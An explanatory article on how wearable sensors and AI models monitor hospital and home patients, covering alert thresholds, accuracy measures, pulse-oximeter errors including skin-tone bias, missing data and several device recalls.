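# AI and connected sensors in patient monitoring: how they fail and who is accountable

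## How does a reading from a body sensor become an alert?

Patient monitoring is the repeated measurement of a patient's vital signs, so that staff can act before an illness turns dangerous. The usual signs are heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Machines measure these signs continuously in intensive care, while nurses on ordinary wards measure them by hand a few times a day. Over the past decade, manufacturers have introduced small wireless sensors that extend continuous measurement to ordinary wards and patients' homes. No nurse can study thirty streams of numbers at once, so software analyses them and sends an alert, meaning any message that prompts staff to check on a patient. An alarm is a narrower term for a bedside monitor's signal that a reading has crossed a limit. Some of this software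 applies a simple cutoff, and some uses rules derived by machine learning from the records of past patients.

### Why hospitals want continuous readings

Ward staff around the world check vital signs once every four to eight hours, according to *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* (2025). Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026) note in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* that one set of checks takes about five minutes. A round of a 25-bed ward therefore takes about two hours of nursing time, so staff cannot check every patient hourly.

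*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which surgical patients wore continuous monitors whose readings the staff could not see. About a fifth of the patients spent at least ten minutes per hour with an oxygen saturation below 90%. Checks every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which saturation stayed that low for a whole hour.

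*From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of 32 studies of hospital wearables, describes a similar gap after abdominal surgery. Continuous monitors found oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of patients, while routine checks found it in 16%. This difference probably overstates the monitors' benefit, because a short dip to 91% in a sleeping patient may need no treatment, and the studies did not consistently report whether anyone acted on the extra episodes. The finding that about half of the same patients spent more than ten minutes below 85% is harder to dismiss.

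Long intervals between checks are made worse when nurses under pressure skip checks or leave scores incomplete. Connell and Weissman (2026), who are critical-care clinicians, write in *The promise and pragmatics of wearable continuous monitoring on hospital wards* that patients too often reach them hours after someone charted warning signs. A better sensor does not help if staff record a warning and nobody reads it.

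### Where patients wear sensors, and what the sensors measure

Patients are monitored most heavily in intensive care, where staff are rarely more than a few steps away. Wires connect chest electrodes, a finger probe and often a catheter in an artery to a bedside monitor, which displays the heart's electrical signal (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), the pulse and the blood pressure as moving waves. Ventilators and infusion pumps also supply data (Azamfirei, Veres and colleagues, *Smart Cardiac ICU*, 2026).

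Telemetry is used for patients who are well enough to leave that setting but whose hearts still need monitoring. The patient carries a small transmitter that sends the ECG, and sometimes other vital signs, by radio to a central station. Older systems still connect the patient by wire to a bedside monitor, so the patient has to stay near the bed.

Most ward wearables are adhesive chest patches or wrist monitors. The wrist monitor that Khanna and colleagues used measures oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and ECG, and estimates blood pressure from the time a pulse takes to travel along the arm. Chest patches usually measure less. The Feinstein Institutes, the research arm of the New York hospital group Northwell Health, monitored 888 ward patients with a patch that recorded heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and movement, but not oxygen saturation. *Wearable Continuous Vital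 Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a London trial, pairs a wrist saturation probe with a chest sensor for breathing.

Remote patient monitoring collects such measurements at home for clinicians elsewhere to review. *Wearable sensor derived decompensation index for continuous remote monitoring* (2021) describes a project in which people with COVID-19 spent 28 days wearing a patch that recorded ECG and movement. If their condition seemed to worsen, the clinical team encouraged them to return for care.

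### From the skin to the bedside

Dong and Yang call the whole process the monitor-response pathway and divide it into six stages, from collecting the data to keeping the system in use on the ward. A single alert is easier to follow in eight smaller steps: sensing, transmission, cleaning and windowing, analysis, threshold, notification, bedside assessment and treatment.

A pulse oximeter, the sensor that measures oxygen saturation, shines red and infrared light into the skin. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb the two in different proportions, so the device can calculate saturation at every heartbeat, as *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates* (2014) explains. The device then sends its readings as a continuous series, called the sensor stream, over the hospital's wireless network or, at home, through a phone or internet connection. Part of the analysis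 may run on the device itself. Aziz, Kaçmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, point out that local analysis reduces delay, but the device has less memory and may run a less sensitive model.

Cleaning removes artefacts, which are features of a signal caused by movement, a loose sensor or interference. Windowing divides the stream into stretches and summarises each one. Pulse oximeters use short windows. *Averaging Times for Pulse Oximeter Measurements* (2024), a review of sleep research, found windows from a single heartbeat to ten seconds, most often three seconds. A single-beat window shows every dip in the reading, real or false, while a longer window flattens both kinds. Software that looks for slow decline needs far more data at a time. The COVID-19 project scored the patient on the past 24 hours of data, then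 moved the window forward by one hour and scored the patient again.

Analysis produces a number, and the system sends an alert if that number crosses a threshold. Most ward systems add a delay so that a brief dip does not trigger an alert. In their London trial, Syan and colleagues set the oxygen saturation limit at 85% for 90 seconds, or 80% with no delay. Khanna and colleagues set it at 90% in their North Carolina trial. A patient who settles at 88% would therefore set off an alert in the North Carolina trial but not in the London one. Another ward system in Dong and Yang's review required an abnormal heart rate, breathing rate or temperature to last at least 14 minutes.

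Alerts reach staff in different ways. In North Carolina, they went to a central station and the nurse's phone, then to other nurses, then to the unit manager if nobody dealt with them. In London, the nurse in charge hears the alarm at the nursing station and tells the patient's nurse. Some Dutch hospitals dropped automatic alerts and had nurses review the trends twice a shift. Alerts are either physiological, meaning they report a change in the patient, or technical, meaning they report a fault in the equipment or the connection.

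People carry out the last two steps. In one trial in the review, a nurse examined the patient after a persistent alert, looked for a harmless cause, and followed the hospital's usual escalation rules if there was none. Those rules end with a doctor or a rapid response team, a group with critical-care skills that comes to the ward. Most of the comparative trials kept existing rules like these, so their wearables changed how staff learned of a problem but not who treated it.

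### Fixed limits, added points and learned models

*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026) sorts ward systems by whether they analyze readings with fixed thresholds, early warning scores, or artificial intelligence. Fixed thresholds apply to each vital sign separately. For example, if the threshold for oxygen saturation is 90%, a lower reading triggers an alert regardless of the patient's pulse or breathing rate.

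An early warning score adds up points for several vital signs. The best known is the British National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026) notes that NHS England requires it in ambulances and acute hospitals. NEWS2 gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, plus two if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. On the standard scale, a saturation of 96% or more scores 0, and 91% or less scores 3. Totals run from 0 to 20. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), a patient who scores 1 to 4 needs checks at least every four to six hours, and one who scores 5 or more needs hourly checks and an urgent assessment. At 7, the college's *Chart 2* (2017) calls for an emergency-level response by a team that includes critical-care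 skills. The score leaves out age, frailty and blood tests, an omission that *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) tries to correct.

Machine learning does three different jobs along the pathway, and a claim about "AI monitoring" means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

The software first gives each stretch of signal a signal quality index, a score of how far staff can trust it, and discards the worst stretches. *Domain-independent PPG signal quality assessment framework via representation learning* (2026) treats this check as a precondition for using any optical reading, because distortions often go undetected. The need is greatest at the wrist, the most convenient place for a sensor. Ricci, Vivarelli and colleagues (2026) compared places on the body in *Signal Quality of Reflective-Mode Photoplethysmograms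 Across Anatomical Sites* and found that the wrist gave the poorest signal.

Later in the process, a model can judge whether an alarm is real. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the ECG, the arterial pressure wave and the optical pulse wave to judge whether an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, is true. The study used 5,037 labeled alarms, of which under a third were true. A true alarm may still be useless to a nurse who already knows about the problem. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that no public dataset labels whether alarms are actionable, meaning that they call for an assessment or treatment. Models can therefore learn from public data which alarms are true, but they have far less data for learning which ones warrant a visit.

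The most ambitious job is prediction, in which a deterioration model estimates the risk that a patient will soon become seriously worse. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and nurses' notes on how much oxygen the patient receives. It uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. The model gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. All its inputs come from the hospital's electronic record, so a ward can use a sophisticated model even if nurses still take vital signs by hand every few hours. A ward full of sensors can also rely on fixed limits alone to trigger alerts. The Feinstein Institutes combined a sensor with a sophisticated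 model, using a neural network that continuously processes data from the chest patch.

### How to measure whether alerts are right

Three fractions describe the performance of any of these methods.

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that set off an alert: true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed events).
- Specificity is the share of uneventful cases that stay quiet: correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alerts).
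- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true: true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts).

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patient-days (one patient for one day each) and a patient deteriorates on 20 of them. The software sends an alert on 12 of those 20 days and on 49 of the other 980. Sensitivity is 12/20, or 60%, and specificity is 931/980, or 95%. Of the 61 alerts, 12 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 20%. If the same software were used on a healthier ward, where patients deteriorate on 5 days in 1,000, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would send 3 true alerts and about 50 false ones, a positive predictive value below 6%. The positive predictive value tells nurses what share of the alerts they receive are true, and it depends on the patients as much as on the software.

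At comparable cutoffs, Churpek and colleagues found similar sensitivities for their model (52%) and the original NEWS (50%), but their model had a positive predictive value of 9.0% against 5.4%, or roughly one correct warning in 11 against one in 19. Not every learned model outperforms NEWS. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared scores across 362,926 hospital stays and found that NEWS ranked patients by risk slightly better than the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model. The Feinstein Institutes announced in November 2025 that their network had anticipated more than 83% of unplanned intensive-care transfers. That figure is a sensitivity, and without a positive predictive value as well, nobody can tell how many needless visits the network would cause.

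The choice of cutoff can matter as much as the choice of model. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, several of whom work for the model's maker, tried different cutoffs on one 0–100 score in a Korean hospital:

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78% | 84% | 19.2 |
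| 29 | 59% | 95% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

A standard statistical rule, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, gives an alert threshold of 15. Jang and colleagues preferred 29, accepting more missed events to keep the workload to what they judged a ward can handle, 3 to 10 alerts per 100 patient-days.

### One alert from start to finish

This invented case is based on the North Carolina system, with a deterioration model added. A 68-year-old woman is spending her first night on the ward after bowel surgery and is receiving morphine for pain. At 22:00 a nurse records an oxygen saturation of 95%, 16 breaths a minute, a pulse of 84, and normal blood pressure and temperature. Her NEWS2 score is 1, and the next check is due at 02:00.

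Her wrist sensor samples the light signal 100 times a second. The monitor calculates an oxygen saturation at each heartbeat, averages the last eight seconds, and sends one value every 15 seconds. Soon after midnight the values begin to drift down. At 00:50 the server takes the 20 values from the past five minutes, drops three whose signal quality index was poor because she had turned over, and averages the other 17 to get 91%. Her breathing rate has fallen to 10 and her pulse has risen to 96.

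An alarm with a fixed limit of 90% saturation would not have sounded yet. These readings score 5 points on NEWS2, enough for an urgent response, but nobody is due to calculate that score for another 70 minutes. The deterioration model combines the trend over the past hour with her age and her operation, and its score climbs from 24 to 34, past the hospital's threshold of 30. Five seconds later, her nurse's phone buzzes with the bed number, the model's score and the falling saturation. If the nurse does not acknowledge the message within two minutes, it will go to a colleague.

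The nurse reaches the bed at 00:54 and puts a separate probe on the other hand, which also shows low saturation, at 89%, and confirms the wrist sensor's reading. The patient takes nine breaths in a minute and opens her eyes only when the nurse speaks to her. Her NEWS2 score is now 8, with three points each for saturation and consciousness and one each for breathing and pulse. The nurse sits her up, starts oxygen and calls the rapid response team. Their doctor concludes that the morphine has slowed her breathing and gives naloxone, a drug that reverses morphine's effects. By 01:10 her saturation is 96%, fifty minutes before the next scheduled check.

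Different people control each link, and a fault can enter at any of them:

| Link | Who controls it | Where a fault can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The maker designs the sensor; a nurse fits it | Loose or badly placed sensor |
| Transmission | The hospital's IT department; at home, the patient and the network provider | Lost connection, flat battery |
| Cleaning and windowing | The maker | Artefact passes as a reading, or averaging hides a real dip |
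| Analysis | The developer of the model or score | Patients differ from those in the development data |
| Threshold | The hospital, within the range the maker allows | Limit too strict or too loose |
| Notification | The hospital and its messaging supplier | Wrong recipient, or too many alerts |
| Bedside assessment | The nurse on duty | Late visit or none |
| Treatment | The doctor or rapid response team | Delay or wrong treatment |

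Alert limits change in practice. Dong and Yang describe one trial in which nurses could change a patient's limits after examining the patient, and others in which the researchers loosened the alert settings because the first ones produced too many messages. Averaging windows get much less attention. Most of the sleep studies in the 2024 review did not report which window their oximeters used, so readers cannot tell how many short dips the averaging removed.

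## How do sensor readings go wrong?

A sensor can fail by sending no reading or by sending a wrong one. Timestamps in the record show when a reading is missing. But nothing in the record flags a wrong value that looks normal, so the software averages it, scores it and compares it with the threshold like any other.

### How light becomes an oxygen reading

Most wearable monitors now depend on photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse from light that returns from the skin to a detector. In *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch*, Kouidri, Landais and colleagues (2026) divide this light into a steady part, which depends on the tissue as a whole, and a much smaller part, which varies as each heartbeat pushes in arterial blood. Only the smaller part carries information about arterial blood.

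A pulse oximeter combines its red and infrared measurements into one ratio:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

Blood that is short of oxygen absorbs more red light, so R rises as saturation falls. Makers measure the relationship between R and saturation in healthy volunteers, because light scatters too unpredictably in living tissue to work it out by physics alone. The volunteers breathe low-oxygen air while the makers sample their arterial blood and record which R goes with which saturation. Textbooks approximate the resulting curve as saturation = 110 − 25 × R. If each heartbeat changes the red light by 1% and the infrared by 2%, R is 0.5 and the reading is 97.5%.

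Movement adds its own swing, often of similar size in both colours, which pulls R towards 1, and the curve converts an R of 1 to 85%. If shivering adds a 4% swing to both colours in the patient above, R becomes 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and the reading drops to 89% although her oxygen has not changed. In a patient whose true saturation is 75%, with swings of 1.4% in red and 1% in infrared, the same shivering changes R from 1.4 to 5.4 ÷ 5, or 1.08, and the reading rises to 83%. Movement can therefore make a healthy patient look ill or a very ill patient look less ill, although modern oximeters filter out much of this effect.

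Poor circulation shrinks the pulsing part of the signal. In a cold hand, or in a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, the pulse may change the light by only a tenth of the usual amount, so a normally negligible disturbance becomes as large as the signal. A slipped probe lets light reach the detector without crossing the pulsing tissue, or sends the two colours along different paths, which can make the reading too high or too low. Thick skin, nail polish and smoking can also affect readings, according to a 2021 warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

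### Missed low oxygen in patients with darker skin

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared. Dividing the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part does not fully cancel this effect, although in theory it should, because pigment does not pulse. One likely reason is that the lamps emit a band of colours, which melanin filters unevenly. Another is that makers based many calibration curves on volunteers who mostly had light skin.

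Sjoding and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They paired oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes and looked for hidden low oxygen, defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. At the University of Michigan, they found it in 11.7% of pairs from Black patients and 3.6% of pairs from White patients. In a second group, from intensive care units at many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Fawzy and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility*, found hidden low oxygen in 28.5% of Black and 17.2% of White patients with COVID-19. These percentages are higher partly because they count patients rather than pairs, and many patients had more than one pair.

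Both teams took race from hospital records, which is a rough stand-in for skin colour. Laboratory studies avoid that weakness by comparing people with light and dark skin directly. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cites experiments of this kind that found differences in some oximeters, especially at low saturations. The agency's outside advisers concluded in 2022 that the difference puts patients with dark skin at greater risk, though they thought poor circulation and other factors explained some of it. If an alert system has a limit of 90%, it will miss a patient whose true saturation is 87% but whose oximeter shows 93%.

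The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy can hide larger errors in one group of patients. Manufacturers report the root mean square error, known as Arms, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the oximeter and a blood test. Suppose an oximeter is wrong by 1 percentage point in four-fifths of readings and by 4 points in the remaining fifth, all from patients with dark skin. Its Arms is √(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4²), or 2.0%, which is within the 3% limit that researchers commonly apply.

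The FDA's 2025 draft would change how makers test for this. Healio (2025) describes two ways of grading volunteers' skin under the draft: by eye, for example against the printed shades of the Monk Skin Tone Scale, and by calculating the individual typology angle, which is derived from measured skin colour. A maker whose new device performed comparably across groups would state that on the label. The FDA also asks makers in the draft to re-evaluate oximeters already on sale and send in the data, and it plans to publish a list of devices that pass, as MedTech Dive reported. The draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness or sport.

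None of this is in force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Until it does, its 2013 guidance stands, and even the final version would only be a recommendation. Some makers have acted without waiting for it. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reported an Arms of 1.6% for the sensor across diverse skin tones, and Medtronic has clearance for a processor designed to read more consistently across skin tones. These are the companies' own claims, and a single Arms figure does not show whether the errors are equal in every group.

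### Why breathing is harder to measure than the heartbeat

Breathing rate is harder to measure than heart rate because breathing produces a slow, shallow wave, without the sharp electrical spike that lets software count heartbeats. Chest sensors usually infer breathing from changes in electrical resistance as the lungs fill, from movement of the chest wall, or from the slight effect of breathing on the ECG. Optical sensors look for a slow ripple in the pulse wave. Talking, coughing or turning over can obscure any of these signals. Errors also matter more for breathing, because miscounting by three per minute is a 4% error at 80 heartbeats but a 19% error at 16 breaths.

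On a ward, researchers usually compare the sensor with a nurse's count of the patient's breaths. The nurses in Kouidri and colleagues' study watched the chest for 15 or 30 seconds. A 15-second count is multiplied by four, so the recorded rate is always a multiple of four. A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute will take five or six in 15 seconds, so the nurse records either 20, which scores zero on NEWS2, or 24, which scores two. People also breathe differently when they know someone is counting. Dong and Yang mention a validation study in which some of the rates nurses recorded followed a clinically implausible pattern.

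A disagreement between patch and nurse does not show which of them is wrong. In *Continuous Monitoring of Vital Signs Using Wearable Devices on the General Ward* (2017), Weenk, van Goor and colleagues studied 20 Dutch patients who wore a wrist monitor and a chest patch at the same time. They calculated an early warning score from each device and from the nurses' checks. The wrist monitor's score differed from the nurse's by two points or more in 15% of 86 comparisons, and the patch's in 27%, mostly because of breathing rate. In one case the nurse counted 16 breaths and the patch reported 42, and the patch was almost certainly wrong. Most of the other gaps were between 3 and 8 breaths, and in those cases it is much less clear which was wrong. *The Importance of Respiratory Rate Monitoring* (2020) concludes that both devices need testing against an objective reference.

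Intensive-care monitors are a better reference but still imperfect, because many measure breathing by electrical resistance across the chest, as the wearables do. In *Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring with a Wireless and Wearable Earsensor*, van den Berge, van Loon and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of that method with capnography, which detects carbon dioxide in each breath out. The root-mean-square difference (Arms) was 5.4 breaths a minute, larger than the 4.4 they found for their own ear sensor.

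### What validation studies found

Two of the more careful studies compared wearables with bedside monitors in recovery or intensive care. *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* followed 70 high-risk patients in four European hospitals for a total of 3,212 hours. They wore a chest sensor with an ear clip and an armpit probe. Van den Berge and colleagues followed 21 Dutch patients for a total of 264 hours on their first night after surgery. The table gives the average difference between the wearable and the bedside monitor, followed by the limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences.

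| Vital sign | Chest sensor with ear clip | Ear sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or pulse rate, per minute | 0.0 (−3.5 to 3.4) | 1.2 (−6.1 to 8.4) |
| Breathing rate, per minute | 1.5 (−3.7 to 7.5) | 0.3 (−8.4 to 8.9) |
| Oxygen saturation, percentage points | 0.4 (−3.1 to 4.0) | 1.7 (−1.8 to 5.1) |
| Mean blood pressure, mmHg | 8.9 (−23.3 to 41.2) | not measured |
| Temperature, °C | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.6) | not measured |

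The ear sensor and the chest sensor both measured heart rate well. Their average errors for breathing rate were small, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The ear sensor disagreed with the bedside monitor most when patients took more than 20 breaths a minute, which is when nurses most need an accurate reading. The chest sensor estimated blood pressure from the travel time of the pulse, and these estimates were too inaccurate to act on. A true value of 65 could appear as anything from about 42 to 106.

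The oxygen figures look better than they are. Only 2.7% of the ear sensor's readings came from saturations below 92%, so the study mostly shows that it can recognise a healthy patient. On average, it also read too high, which hides low oxygen. The four-hospital team smoothed the chest sensor's data with a 15-minute moving median before comparing them. That is a reasonable way to remove movement artefacts, but an alert system would be less accurate if it used the raw readings and slower if it smoothed them in the same way. Who ran a study also matters. *Current Evidence for Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring by Wearable Wireless Devices*, a 2020 review, found that employees of the maker had written two of the three validation studies of one widely used chest patch.

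Missing data are a bigger problem than most of these errors. The ear sensor measured oxygen for eight seconds every two minutes but failed to deliver 42% of its oxygen readings, 33% of its breathing rates and 29% of its pulse rates. The bedside monitor lost 0.3% of its oxygen readings. Kouidri and colleagues put a chest patch on 109 surgical patients in three French hospitals, and technical faults meant that 17 of them produced no data. Among the 90 patients whose data could be analysed, 43.8% of the planned five-minute measurements were missing, and many of the rest had no oxygen value, so oxygen was missing at about 53% of the planned times. Obvious artefacts made up less than 1% of the data the patch delivered.

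Data loss varies widely by device and vital sign. Dong and Yang describe a comparison of four wearables on one surgical unit, where losses ranged from about 6% to 38%. On another ward, artefact affected 51% of breathing data but only 19% of heart-rate data. In *Validity and Reliability of Wearable Sensors for Continuous Postoperative Vital Signs Monitoring* (2024), a chest patch recorded either no heart rate or less than five minutes of it in 9 of 58 trauma patients. Breathing rate was missing or limited in 15, and temperature was missing in 28. Connection and calibration problems caused most of these gaps.

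Weenk and colleagues found 306 artefacts in the wrist monitor's data, counting any missing or invalid value that lasted at least a minute. Medical students were present for 111 of them and reported 86. Connection failures caused almost 70% of those 86, or about 60 cases. Nobody knows what caused most of the rest, many of which happened at night and at weekends. Dong and Yang also repeat the 70% figure, but they apply it to all the artefacts. The finding still suggests that the wireless link mattered more than the sensor. The next section covers connection faults.

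A well-run ward would probably lose less data than either 2026 study did, since nobody in the studies was watching the data and reseating loose sensors. But van den Berge and colleagues' patients spent the night in bed, whereas ward patients walk about, which could increase losses.

### Why the gaps are not random

Several things that happen as a patient gets sicker also interrupt the sensor stream. Failing circulation weakens the optical signal. Breathlessness and pain make people restless. Delirium, a sudden confusion that often accompanies infection or low oxygen, leads patients to pull sensors off. Doctors send deteriorating patients for scans, and staff may have to remove the patch first. Losing a third of the readings by chance would be tolerable, because the rest would still describe the patient fairly, but these losses are more likely when the patient is deteriorating.

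Sensor data sometimes go missing because the patient is unwell. In one hospital programme that Dong and Yang reviewed, the device came off 21% of patients early, for reasons that included agitated delirium, skin problems and refusal. Van den Berge and colleagues enrolled 28 patients, one of whom was too agitated to wear the ear sensor and so was not counted in its accuracy figures. Many studies exclude people with delirium or cognitive impairment because they cannot consent. Other gaps have harmless causes, such as a patient feeling well and going for a walk, and the studies do not show which kind is more common. Van den Berge and colleagues' bedside record was almost complete, so a similar study could use one to check whether patients' oxygen levels were lower during the wearable's gaps.

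Software can make a gap in sensor readings worse by the way it fills it. One common method carries the last value forward until a new one arrives. Suppose a confused patient pulls off her probe at 02:20 and a nurse replaces it just before 03:30, on a ward with an alert limit of 90%.

| Time | True saturation | Sensor reading | Value the software uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
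| 02:15 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 02:30 | 92% | none | 94% |
| 02:45 | 90% | none | 94% |
| 03:00 | 88% | none | 94% |
| 03:15 | 86% | none | 94% |
| 03:30 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

With a complete record, the alert would have sounded at 03:00. Instead it sounded at 03:30, and only because a nurse happened to come by. Across the four missing readings, the patient's true average was 89%, but the software's average, based on filled-in values, was 94%. A deterioration model that uses trends does no better, because the filled-in values form a flat line, like a stable patient's readings. To fix this, the software can give each value an expiry time and mark it as missing once that time passes, though staff will then get more messages about missing data.

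### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

An expiry time does not help when readings keep arriving but are wrong. The FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus, made by Abbott Diabetes Care, are sensors that people with diabetes wear to track their glucose continuously. A phone app or handheld reader displays the values and sounds alarms. Abbott intends the readings to replace most fingerprick blood tests, so patients use the sensor alone to decide on food and insulin.

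The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports that some batches of sensors gave readings lower than the true glucose, and that over an extended period these readings could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin. Both mistakes raise glucose that may already be too high. Suppose a man's glucose is 200 mg/dL but the sensor shows 65, low enough that many people would treat it. He drinks juice and delays his insulin. His glucose climbs, and if the sensor keeps reading far too low, the high-glucose alarm won't sound.

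Abbott wrote to customers on November 24, 2025, telling them to check their sensors' serial numbers and to stop using and discard any affected sensors. The FDA issued an early alert on December 2 and had classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category, by February 4, 2026. As of January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Such reports do not prove that the device caused the harm, and readers cannot calculate a rate of injury or death from the notice because it does not give the number of sensors affected.

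The readers and the apps were not part of the problem. A working sensor could produce a value of 65. The value arrived on time, so a check for missing data would not have caught it. A check on the rate of change would also have missed it if the readings stayed low and moved smoothly.

### What the defences can and cannot catch

A signal quality index assesses the shape of the signal. Software may compare each pulse wave with a clean template, measure the pulse's strength, or use a motion sensor to mark when the patient moved. These checks catch many of the errors that occur on a ward, but they cannot detect an error in converting a clean signal into a number. They therefore miss errors caused by skin pigmentation, where the pulse wave can look perfect while the saturation reading is four points too high. A strict index also discards data. The ear sensor lost 42% of its oxygen readings partly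 because it rejected poor signals automatically.

Simple plausibility rules can discard accurate readings. Kouidri and colleagues classed a change in oxygen saturation of eight points or more between consecutive readings as an artefact. That is defensible in a research study, but in a live system the same rule could delete the first sign that a patient had choked or that a lung had collapsed, because saturation can fall that far in five minutes.

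Comparing sensors helps detect errors when the sensors fail independently. If the pulse rate from the optical sensor matches the heart rate from the ECG, the optical sensor is probably following real heartbeats, and software can use the same comparison to reject false alarms. But the oxygen reading can still be wrong even when the rates match. The rates can also differ when neither device is faulty. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, some beats are too weak to produce a pulse in the skin.

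Showing uncertainty would at least make staff more careful with borderline values. A reading of 92% from the ear sensor is compatible with a true saturation of about 87% to 94%, based on van den Berge and colleagues' figures, so the patient may or may not need help. A nurse who saw that range might fetch another probe. But the range comes from 20 patients on one recovery unit, so it is a poor guide to patients unlike them. The screen would also give no warning if a faulty batch of sensors produced errors outside that range.

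Software can also withhold a score when the data are poor. The chest sensor in the four-hospital study withholds individual vital signs when noise has corrupted the signal. This is safer than guessing, provided that someone learns of the gap and measures the patient by hand. If the display just stays blank, the patients who move most and have the weakest circulation get the least monitoring.

When a sensor value is plausible and arrives on time but is wrong, only an independent measurement can reveal the error. Abbott told patients to use a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms, and the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page advises people at home not to rely on an oximeter alone and to keep track of how they feel. Someone who is asleep or sedated cannot follow that advice. In hospital, an arterial blood test would show whether the reading was right, but it requires a needle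 in the wrist, and ward staff seldom order one unless they already suspect that something is wrong.

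## What happens when monitoring fails without anyone noticing?

A silent failure is a fault that stops monitoring or alerting without giving any sign. A wrong reading appears on a screen, where a suspicious nurse can check it, but a silent failure leaves nothing to check. Suppose the server in the invented case of the bowel-surgery patient had crashed at midnight. The nurse's phone would have stayed quiet while the patient's oxygen fell, just as it would have if the patient had been sleeping safely, and the nurse would not have found out until the 02:00 check.

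A working system is also often silent. At the cutoff that Jang and colleagues preferred, a 30-bed ward gets about two alerts a day. If alerts arrive at random, about 38% of twelve-hour night shifts pass without one, so a nurse who gets no alerts all night has little reason to suspect a failure. As a hospital cuts needless alerts, these silent shifts become more common, and a failed system can go unnoticed for longer.

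One design choice can determine whether a fault is silent. GE HealthCare's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) describes two ways the same telemetry server can lose patient data. In the first, the hospital loses a patient's ECG, oxygen readings and alarms until someone restarts the server, but the central station only shows "NO COMM" in the patient's window, with no sound or flashing. In the second, which affects patients who also have a bedside monitor, the hospital loses only the ECG, yet the station shows "OFF NETWORK", flashes and sounds an alarm. GE HealthCare calls the situation unlikely and knows of no injuries. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE HealthCare* (2026) gives the cause as software design and places the fault in the middle of the agency's three categories.

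### Two years of missing heart events

Philips runs a service called mobile cardiac outpatient telemetry for people at home who may have heart rhythm problems. The patient wears a sensor that sends an ECG to the company's Monitoring Service Application. This software picks out stretches that look abnormal, called events, and passes them to a cardiology technician, who decides whether the patient's doctor needs to know. Technicians can review only what the software passes to them, though Philips advertises that they review every report, urgent or routine.

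Between July 2022 and July 2024, the Monitoring Service Application did not pass on some heart events. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the fault to a disabled step called Secondary Analysis. The record does not describe this step, but the name suggests a second look at events that the first analysis had not settled. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* adds that some of the lost events met the criteria for notifying a doctor. These included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, fast rhythms from the upper or lower chambers, and heart block, in which some or all of the signals from the upper chambers never reach the lower ones.

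The software had already identified these rhythms, but they were lost afterwards. Doctors kept getting reports, some of which left events out. If the service had stopped altogether, they would probably have called within days. A doctor who ordered monitoring because a patient had fainted could have taken an incomplete report as reassurance and looked for another cause. A patient with atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke, could have gone without blood thinners.

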